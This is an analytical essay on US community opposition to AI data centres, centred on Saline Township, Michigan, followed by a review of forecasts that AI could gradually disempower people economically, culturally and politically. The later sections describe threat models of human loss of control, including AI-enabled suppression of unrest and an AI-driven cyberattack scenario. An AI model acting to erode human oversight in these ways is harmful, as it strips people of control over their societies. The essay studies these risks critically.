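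Officials may know about a project for months before the first public hearing. Technology companies often ask them to sign confidentiality agreements that cover water use, electricity demand and possible sites. Lawfare reported that city, county and utility officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, discussed a data centre for more than a year without telling the public. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a rumour can raise land prices or alert a competitor. But secrecy means that residents join the discussion when the deal is nearly complete and hard to change.

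Developers also ask for tax breaks. A 2025 Michigan law exempts data centres from state and local use taxes, and companies can ask the host community to cut their property tax. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, pointed out that the state created these local cuts for manufacturers that would bring many jobs. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so much of what it can offer a town is tax revenue.

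The town has no control over electricity rates. If a utility has to build power lines or generators for a data centre, it normally recovers the cost from its customers, at rates that a state commission approves. Suppose it spends $1 billion on equipment for one data centre and plans to recover the money in equal parts over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five, $750 million remains unpaid, or $375 for each of 2 million other customers. A contract with minimum payments and exit fees can put this risk on the data centre's owner. Without one, customers throughout the utility's territory share the risk, even in towns that turned data centres away.

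### Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people in Washtenaw County, Michigan. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked to build a data centre on 250 acres of a 575-acre farmland site. The company did not at first name the data centre's users, which turned out to be Oracle and OpenAI.

The township board considered the request on 10 September 2025. Sheldon reports in *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center* that 21 of the 24 residents who spoke opposed it. The board refused the request by four votes to one. Its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the township's long-term plan and that the emergency services were not ready for it.

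Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. In Michigan, this can mean that a township lists a land use in its zoning code but zones no land for it. Saline's code had an industrial category, which the developer's lawyers called "mere window dressing", but the township had no land zoned industrial.

The landowners were also preparing to claim damages. According to one resident, the township's lawyers had frightened the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. A judgment of that size would have cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident. The township's lawyer, Fred Lucas, had said such an outcome was rare but possible.

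In October, after more than two hours behind closed doors, the board voted four to one to settle, with only the township supervisor, James Marion, opposed. The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce like any other court order. Related Digital promised $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. It also accepted a noise limit and agreed not to use water for cooling or expand the site. Lucas called the deal "the lesser of two evils" in an interview with Planet Detroit (2025) and argued that the township would have received none of these protections if it had lost in court. Residents' objections therefore changed how the company would build the data centre but did not stop it.

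On 14 January 2026 the board rezoned the site for industry, which would have given opponents another chance by allowing a referendum. Two weeks later it unanimously reversed the decision. Another lawyer for the township, David Landry, explained that the consent judgment permitted the data centre whatever the zoning map showed. Farm zoning would also keep other industries off the site if the data centre ever closed. This was a reasonable way to protect the land, but residents cannot hold a referendum on a consent judgment (Sheldon, *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path*, 2026). One resident, Kathryn Haushalter, asked the board whether residents should "just shrug, shut up, and take it" (ClickOnDetroit, *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum*, 2026). A judge later refused to let her intervene in the settlement.

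The state utility commission had meanwhile approved contracts to supply the site with 1.4 gigawatts of electricity. Running at full power all year, the site would use more electricity than a million average American homes. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, complained that the commission had received more than 5,500 public comments but approved the contracts without a contested case, in which outside groups can demand documents and present evidence (Michigan Attorney General, 2025). The commission replied that its conditions protected customers better than those in any similar contract in the country. The public could not check this because parts of the published contracts were blacked out. Nessel and several environmental groups took the commission to the state's Court of Appeals. The groups said customers could face nearly $500 million in upfront costs, Davidson (2026) reported in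 August.

The settlement also required the township to give the data centre a 50% property tax cut for 12 years. The project was valued at $4.8 billion when the board agreed to this. By July 2026 its value had risen to $43 billion, which would make the tax cut worth $147 million a year, or nearly $1.8 billion in all. After listening to residents for almost two hours, the board approved the cut only on the original $4.8 billion, which would have been worth less than $20 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). Three days later the board granted the full cut because its lawyer had warned that the cap violated the consent judgment.

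By then two of the board's five members had resigned. Zink left in May and cited death threats over the data centre, although she had spoken against the rezoning. Marion, who had cast the only vote against the settlement, left in June.

In Augusta Township, in the same county, the board approved a rezoning for another data centre, which allowed residents to petition for a referendum. They voted the rezoning down in August 2026. Opponents also began a campaign to recall all seven of the township's elected officials. Saline's board had at first sided with its residents, but that led to a lawsuit and a settlement that no referendum could overturn. Saline's residents therefore ended up with less say than Augusta's, whose board had opposed them. Augusta's victory may not last, because in December 2026 the developer of a Google data centre elsewhere in the region was exploring a new project there,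 according to *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026).

### How widespread the opposition is

The share of local government meetings that mentioned data centres rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% in the spring of 2026, according to *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026). The paper draws on nearly 150,000 meeting transcripts from 48 states, dating from 2007 to 2026, and identifies 1,707 meetings that discussed data centres. Discussion of casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which towns also often fight over, increased little. The transcripts provide a check on news reports of angry meetings, which could give a false picture of the country because local disputes make good stories.

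Rauh and colleagues divided the relevant parts of these meetings into about 10,000 passages of ten sentences each. They classified 128 passages by hand and used an AI model to classify the rest by topic, speaker and tone. Among passages that were either favourable or hostile to data centres, about 62% were favourable in meetings where only officials discussed the subject, compared with about 20% in meetings where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking.

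The gap is large, but it may exaggerate how far officials and residents disagree. People who oppose a project have more reason to attend a meeting than people who don't mind it. A project that draws a crowd may also be worse than one that only officials discuss. The AI model's mistakes are a smaller concern. It assigned the opposite tone to only four of the 67 passages that the researchers had marked as clearly positive or negative. However, the test was easier than it should have been, because the researchers had also used the hand-classified passages as examples in the model's instructions.

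A national Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that the people at the meetings are not unusual. Only 14% of Americans said they would support a data centre in their community (Planet Detroit, July 2026), though the rest were not all opposed, since people can also be unsure or indifferent.

Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs, tries to measure how often opposition succeeds. It searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes. In the first quarter of 2026 it counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed, compared with $156 billion worth in all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

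These totals include many projects that may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers disputes up to March 2025, lists only $18 billion of projects as blocked. One Arizona project accounted for $14 billion of that. Its developer withdrew it in May 2024, then announced a similar one nearby three months later with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch warned that power supplies, regulation and market conditions can also delay projects. It sells its full reports, so it benefits when opposition looks important, and outsiders cannot easily check the details. The figures are better evidence that opposition has spread than of how much construction it has prevented.

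The fall in the second quarter is hard to interpret for the same reason. Protesters may have lost momentum, or developers may have started avoiding hostile places. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that state and local governments were increasingly restricting data centres before anyone proposed one. Projects never proposed because of these restrictions would not appear among the blocked ones.

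On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Six local votes earlier in the year also went against data centres.

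Places with a ballot measure are not typical, because a vote often happens only after opponents collect enough signatures. More than half of the 40 results came from Ohio, and nine of the measures were not binding. Still, these were secret ballots open to every local voter, including those who never attend meetings, and supporters of data centres had lost almost all of them.

### Bills, water, secrecy and distrust

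People at local meetings about data centres talked most about practical matters. Rauh and colleagues found that land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities each came up in roughly 25 to 40% of these meetings. Jobs and taxes came up in 20 to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10 to 15%. Speakers were most positive about economic development and most negative about air quality.

People in Cochabamba protested after their water bills had gone up, whereas Americans often objected to data centres before construction began, when most of these harms were still in the future. They had to judge whether a company would keep its promises about noise and water, and whether regulators would protect them from higher bills. Those who distrusted companies or officials therefore saw larger material risks in the same project than those who trusted them.

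Secrecy made those assurances harder to believe. In Lenox Township, Michigan, four of the five board members faced recall petitions in 2026 over rumours of a data centre, although officials said nobody had planned one. Residents had obtained emails between officials and a developer. Elsewhere, a five-year confidentiality agreement with Amazon stayed hidden for two years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anger at the power company there grew into a campaign to replace it with a community-run nonprofit.

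Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, said in The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For* that many people join the opposition when a proposal appears "overnight" without any meaningful public decision. But she also said that data centres have material and often immediate effects, and thought higher electricity bills were the most immediate for many people.

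Some of the anger is about AI itself. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) described the disputes as a substitute for a wider argument about jobs and daily life. Someone who fears losing work to AI cannot vote on how OpenAI trains its models but may be able to vote on rezoning land for a data centre. Opposition to reactors was a similar substitute in Soviet Lithuania. Americans, by contrast, are free to criticise AI companies directly, but they have few official ways to stop them.

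It is hard to tell how much of the opposition is about having no say. The topics that Rauh and colleagues reported do not include secrecy or exclusion from decisions, so a speaker who complained about both water and a secret agreement might be counted only under water. Of the 27 measures that voters approved in November, 17 banned all or some data centres, while only two required voters' approval for future projects. This suggests that most campaigns wanted to keep data centres out more than they wanted a new procedure. But a town that can pass a ban already has a say, so these results do not settle how much of the opposition comes from lacking one.

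Offers of money are a rough test of whether opponents mainly fear material harm. If they do, a better offer should win many of them over, as an offer of land did in Gujarat. In Lyon Township, a developer offered a $10 million package in July 2026, along with commitments on water, noise and lighting. Some residents still objected that the package was too small and the process not open enough. In Saline, Tim Bruneau thought the township should either have demanded far more money or refused to settle. Fear of material harm probably explains why most people first object, while secrecy and exclusion help explain why they direct so much of their anger at local officials.

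### How towns lose their veto

A local veto works only if the town can afford to defend it in court. Saline's board gave up within weeks of the lawsuit, before any court had decided whether its zoning was unlawful. Developers elsewhere have also started to sue, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The threat of a lawsuit can work even when the case is weak, because a small township risks more than a large developer does. Lucas thought other communities might have more room to resist, since Saline's lack of industrial land had made it vulnerable.

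Developers can also try again after a defeat, so opponents have to win every time to keep a project out. Lyon Township refused a project in May, but by July the developer had submitted its fourth application there. Between attempts, a developer can improve its offer, wait for an election or find another site.

States can remove local vetoes. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts certain large data centres from local zoning and noise rules and leaves the host county 30% of the property tax they pay. A 2023 Michigan law lets developers of large wind and solar farms seek approval from the state utility commission if local rules are stricter than the state's. Michigan could do the same for data centres. Supporters of such laws can fairly argue that a region may need projects, including clean energy, that no town wants nearby.

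Other states have moved in the opposite direction, much as some sided with farmers against the railroads in the 1870s. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered a temporary statewide ban. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. Later that year, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. States, unlike townships, can also address electricity rates.

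The federal government has mostly taken the developers' side. President Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). His administration has signalled that it may override objections from states and build on federal land, where a town's zoning would matter much less.

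### Whether local victories affect the companies

A town that blocks a data centre may still have little effect on the companies behind it. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI companies can absorb the loss of many local disputes, noting that American companies were spending about $750 billion on data centres that year. A company that loses one site can build at another, and the loss does not limit its money, its lobbying or how it uses its AI.

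Schneier and Sanders suspected that the companies preferred an argument about data centres to one about how people should use AI in schools, hospitals and law firms. They thought opponents did best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead, and usually lost to well-funded projects, with Saline as the main example. They wanted campaigners to demand taxes on AI computing, limits on corporate money in politics and AI systems under public control. They also thought demand for large data centres might fall as smaller models improved, in which case a movement concerned only with buildings would lose its purpose.

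Their distinction between speculative and well-funded projects is plausible, but they gave no figures for it, and there are exceptions. Local opposition and residents' lawsuits had delayed a $24.7 billion complex in Prince William County, Virginia, even though two large data centre companies were behind it. A long delay can hurt a company racing its competitors.

Local campaigns can also grow into larger ones. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. By 2026 data centres had become an issue in Michigan's campaigns for governor and the US Senate. Jocelyn Benson, a candidate for governor, proposed public hearings and possible moratoriums for companies that broke the rules. She also faced repeated questions about her husband's job at the company developing the Saline site. Schneier and Sanders are right that blocking a data centre does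 not give anyone influence over an AI company, but people who meet to block one may later make larger demands.

Opposition also comes from both parties, which makes it harder for either to ignore. Data Center Watch reviewed politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts and found that 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Republicans more often objected to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental damage, though both worried about the strain on the power grid.

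### Threats and violence

The opposition has been overwhelmingly peaceful, but a few people have threatened or attacked those they blame. In Saline, threats drove Zink, a local official, to resign, even though nobody carried them out. She had herself argued against the project before the board settled.

In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt. The general motive is fairly clear from the note, but whether the attacker thought lawful opposition had failed is not. Gibson held elected office, and opponents could still campaign against him and the project.

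In the same month, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The man prosecutors accused had written about the danger of AI causing human extinction, not about ordinary people losing influence over it. Someone who expects extinction might attack a company even if voters fully controlled it, because the voters could be making a fatal mistake. The case is therefore poor evidence that losing influence leads to violence, although such a person may also believe that nobody in power is listening.

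Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, has argued that AI can become a source of grievance, whereas researchers on extremism have more often worried about its use for propaganda or planning. His approach is useful here because people can blame AI for very different things. One attacker may be angry about a building in the neighbourhood, another about a lost job, and a third may fear for humanity's survival. A single count of "anti-AI violence" would show how often people attack AI's supporters, but not what the attackers want or whether a better hearing would have stopped them.

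Events in Saline give some support to the idea that people become angrier when they lose lawful ways to influence a decision. The worst hostility became public after the settlement had shut residents out of a decision that their board had first made in their favour. But the threats may have come from one or two people, and officials may also receive threats in places where residents can still vote on a project. A fair test would compare many towns where opponents lost a referendum with many where they lost through a settlement or state decision. If lack of influence matters, officials should receive fewer threats in the referendum towns.

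Police have to investigate threats and may reasonably watch for further attacks, but critics fear that police will also treat lawful opponents as potential extremists. Most opponents speak at meetings, sign petitions and request public records, and only a handful have threatened anyone. If police keep files on people for attending a hearing, cautious residents may stay at home. Officials would then hear less from moderate opponents and could easily assume, wrongly, that they accept the data centres.

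## Forecasts that AI will make people's participation unnecessary

A town can bargain with an AI company because the company needs its land. Most people own nothing that AI companies need as much, and their influence over large systems comes mainly from their work, taxes and votes. Several forecasters have recently predicted that AI will make people's work and taxes unnecessary and their votes much weaker. They disagree about whether people would accept this without resisting.

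### The argument step by step

The best-known forecast comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system rebels and nobody deliberately seizes power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
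2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, the others may follow.
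6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. This claim is hard to test because no economy or state has ever run without human labour. Earlier cases also show only a weak link between being needed and being served. Egypt's rulers needed peasants to dig canals but gave them little influence, while Kuwait's rulers hardly need their citizens' work and still provide for them.

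### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they earn money from their own work.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs. AI may be able to do those other jobs too. A firm that had people check every decision would lose business to one that did not. Companies and students would also have less reason to invest in skills that AI might soon acquire, which would speed up the replacement of people by AI.

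In the milder forecast, people grow richer through shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable. Strikes and boycotts would do little to prevent either outcome, because companies could replace strikers with AI and people without wages would have little spending to withhold.

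### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume more of the material in circulation. They compare humanity's possible future to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

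People also need a shared understanding of a problem before they can organise against it. If they get most of their news, advice and companionship from AI, they may find it harder to reach that understanding, and new forms of manipulation may appear faster than people learn to recognise them.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. Its main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, these entered the training data of later models, and several of those models could easily imitate it. Sydney shows that AI systems can pass on a cultural pattern, but this one spread because people found it entertaining.

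### The state

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, and to apply the law as officials and judges. People in any of these roles can refuse to cooperate, as Soviet officers did in August 1991. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all three kinds of dependence. They also think a government with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on it.

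In a hypothetical example of the tax argument, a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on wages. Workers threaten a three-month general strike unless the government meets a demand that would cost it 10 units. The strike would cost the state a quarter of its annual wage taxes, or 20 units, so giving in is cheaper. Some years later, AI companies pay most of the taxes, and wage taxes bring in only 20 of the 100 units. The same strike would now cost the state 5 units, so the government saves money by waiting for it to end.

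The example assumes that AI companies keep running during the strike and that total revenue stays the same. If AI instead quadrupled the state's revenue to 400 units, wages could supply 20% of it and still bring in 80. The strike would again cost the government 20 units, so it would have reason to pay the 10. But it would also have another 320 units a year that the strike could not reduce, and it could spend some of them on police.

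People might still be able to protect themselves by voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they fear that politicians will rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and that governments will have less to lose by taking rights away from people who contribute little. The disagreement is partly about whether democracy can last once a government needs people only for their votes.

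### Why the remedies may fail

A change in one area could weaken people's position in the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still eat, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and say.

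Companies that profit from AI can also spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Laws could require human oversight or limit what AI may own, but they would reduce the profit from AI, and larger reductions would create a stronger incentive to evade them. A country that enforced such laws strictly could fall behind others that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps. They say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent disempowerment, though they believe people can still intervene.

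How far this pessimism is justified depends on how much countries lose by keeping people involved. Countries already accept some losses of this kind. Jury trials, for example, are slower than leaving verdicts to judges. Countries may be less willing to accept such losses if AI makes their rivals much richer or stronger.

### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the behaviour of oil states. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay off existing workers, starting with the most junior. They argue that once AI can do nearly all work, governments and companies will earn little by educating people, employing them or keeping them healthy. They cite the economist Matthew Barnett's estimate of a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045.

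AI resembles oil in that both require a lot of capital, a few companies or governments may control them, and both can bring in money without most citizens' work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

But the same income can lead to very different results. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Supporters of the oil analogy sometimes ignore such differences. *Position*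 (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, wrongly claims that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of most Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, because it could detect nearly all serious opposition, armed drones might defeat an uprising, and rulers could withdraw their concessions once the danger had passed.

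AI could be worse for people than oil because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they sell their oil to human customers abroad. Drago and Laine think much of an AI economy could eventually consist of companies trading with one another, with few ordinary customers. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

AI could also be less harmful than oil. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which was a democracy long before they existed, as Norway was before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that oil did little damage to countries that were already fairly democratic, although they warn that few countries are governed as well as Norway. AI models are also much easier to share than oilfields, since anyone with suitable computers can run a model once its developer has released it. Economists still dispute how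 much oil harms democracy, so forecasts based on the comparison with oil are uncertain too.

### Decline or collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may look orderly and prosperous while people lose control of it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects a more violent outcome. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse.

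Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake news and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling at home cannot work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

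In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many states would break down at once, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without even a mass protest. Lost influence also plays a smaller part in Kasirzadeh's scenario. People have less say because surveillance discourages them from speaking freely, but society collapses mainly because its systems are fragile and closely connected.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but she argues that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That example also weakens her case, because most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario shows how several AI risks could make one another worse, but it gives no evidence of how likely this is.

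### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both forecasts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, AI companies might use their profits to lobby for weaker rules and so make still larger profits. But layoffs could also help elect a government that restricts AI, which would slow the process down. Jedlička thinks the forecasts omit this second kind of feedback and treat people as onlookers.

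He attributes the omission to the forecasters' tendency to see society as a set of connected systems and pay little attention to groups with opposing interests. He thinks this leads them to a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He describes several ways people might change the course of events.

People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if their employers' bad decisions caused the layoffs.

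Beliefs can also help people organise. Marx's theory of class conflict gave workers' movements a cause and their opponents something to organise against. Jedlička imagines a similar conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and people who have lost jobs or independence because of it. Many of the latter would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023.

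The results would differ between countries because their institutions differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese state controls both companies and public debate. Early choices can also be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Jedlička therefore doubts that all countries would follow the same path to a global and permanent loss of influence.

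Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children became attached to robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may defend them, while others may feel that AI is limiting their freedom and resist it.

Jedlička concludes that upheaval may come before the technology that people fear. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so quickly that it transforms society. Jedlička defines a "social singularity" as a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest does not qualify. Fear of a technological singularity could then lead people to prevent it.

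He concedes that disempowerment could proceed quietly for years before unrest broke out. He also concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, or ignore all warnings and let AI development continue. He admits that he has not worked out when each of these responses would decide the outcome.

Jedlička's claim that the forecasts include only harmful feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, regulation and new democratic institutions, and explain why they expect such efforts to struggle. Kasirzadeh includes riots and resistance to surveillance, and allows for temporary recoveries. But unrest mostly makes the collapse worse in her scenario, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI policing to suppress unrest. Neither forecast includes a detailed case in which resistance succeeds, so Jedlička is right that they underestimate the range of possible outcomes.

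Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who had been smashing textile machines since 1811, and mechanisation continued. Farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. American protests against data centres support Jedlička's point about timing, because many residents objected before construction began.

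### What upheaval would have to achieve

People who forecast gradual disempowerment can reply that a revolt would not by itself prove them wrong. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An uprising that wins a monthly payment, or ends in defeat, may leave them without influence or a way to regain it. A revolt would refute the forecast only if it restored their influence or kept open a way to do so.

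Governments may respond to unrest in ways that hide the underlying problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments repeatedly send emergency relief to industries in visible trouble while people's role in the economy keeps shrinking. The relief would help the victims of each crisis without giving them more control.

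People might also lose influence through ordinary use of AI, with no single event to protest against. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before workers compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with other people who use AI assistants. People with assistants could win by working faster and more cheaply, even if their work reflected human values less well. Because every user would have chosen the assistant freely, there might be nobody obvious to blame.

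International competition strengthens this reply, because a successful revolt in one country would not stop AI development elsewhere. Earlier cases also show that people can put up with a serious loss of influence for years, as the Dutch parents did.

The reply is too convenient if both quiet and revolt count as support for the forecast. A fair test would be whether workers or voters win an enforceable say over AI and keep it after AI can do their jobs. If they do in several large economies, Kulveit and colleagues will have been too pessimistic. Jedlička could also be right about the next few years and Kulveit and colleagues about a later period, because people can resist most effectively while institutions still need them.

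### What the labour market showed in late 2026

By late 2026 AI had affected some American jobs but had not made workers unnecessary. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

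The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after someone leaves. Goldman's broader estimate in June was that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affected. The bank also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so employers may have changed how they explained their decisions, or a few large announcements may have inflated the May figure. Total employment fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but a weak month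 can have many causes.

A Census Bureau survey found that only 25% of American workplaces used AI, compared with more than 60% in computing and publishing. Goldman found that job growth was weaker and unemployment higher in parts of the economy that had adopted more AI. In August the bank had described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but an October memo reported that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

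Young people seem to have had particular trouble finding work. Faisal's *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment about 19% lower than expected among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would cut junior hiring first. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that, among people who lose jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over are suffering most, and the search for a new job takes about five weeks longer.

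These figures are evidence against any claim that AI has already made most people economically unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence about the future. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first because people still do the tasks that AI cannot, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Good employment figures therefore cannot rule out their forecast. Better early signs would be a lasting fall in workers' share of national income, or a large fall in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages.

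### The leverage that workers still have

Some workers have used strikes to win limits on automation. About 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and under their new contract studios could not require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 and later won protections against automated port equipment. Both groups had strong unions, and their employers could not yet replace them.

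Companies may also need their staff more than managers realise. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that convincing AI output can hide a firm's dependence on people who understand how its systems work and can repair them. In one trial he cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the trial is poor evidence about current tools. Rohde's wider point still matters because employees gain little bargaining power from being essential if managers discover it only after dismissing them.

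The AI industry depends on electricians, builders and power workers. The construction boom probably gives them more leverage, since delays are costly. This leverage may be temporary, and the people whose jobs AI threatens in customer service, marketing and graphic design do not share it.

Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and slower hiring makes organising even harder. A mass layoff affects many colleagues on the same day, whereas graduates who cannot find a first job may not know how many others are in the same position. These graduates can still vote and protest, but they cannot strike because they have no employer.

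## Control of advanced AI by a few companies and governments

People who cannot strike can still try to influence AI through governments, courts and the companies that build it. As of late 2026, executives at a few companies decide which advanced systems to train, how to test them and when to release them. The US government is both their regulator and a major customer. Some researchers fear that AI could give such a small group lasting power over everyone else, with nobody able to limit it.

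### Who owns the chips and builds the models

Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on companies like these for computing power.

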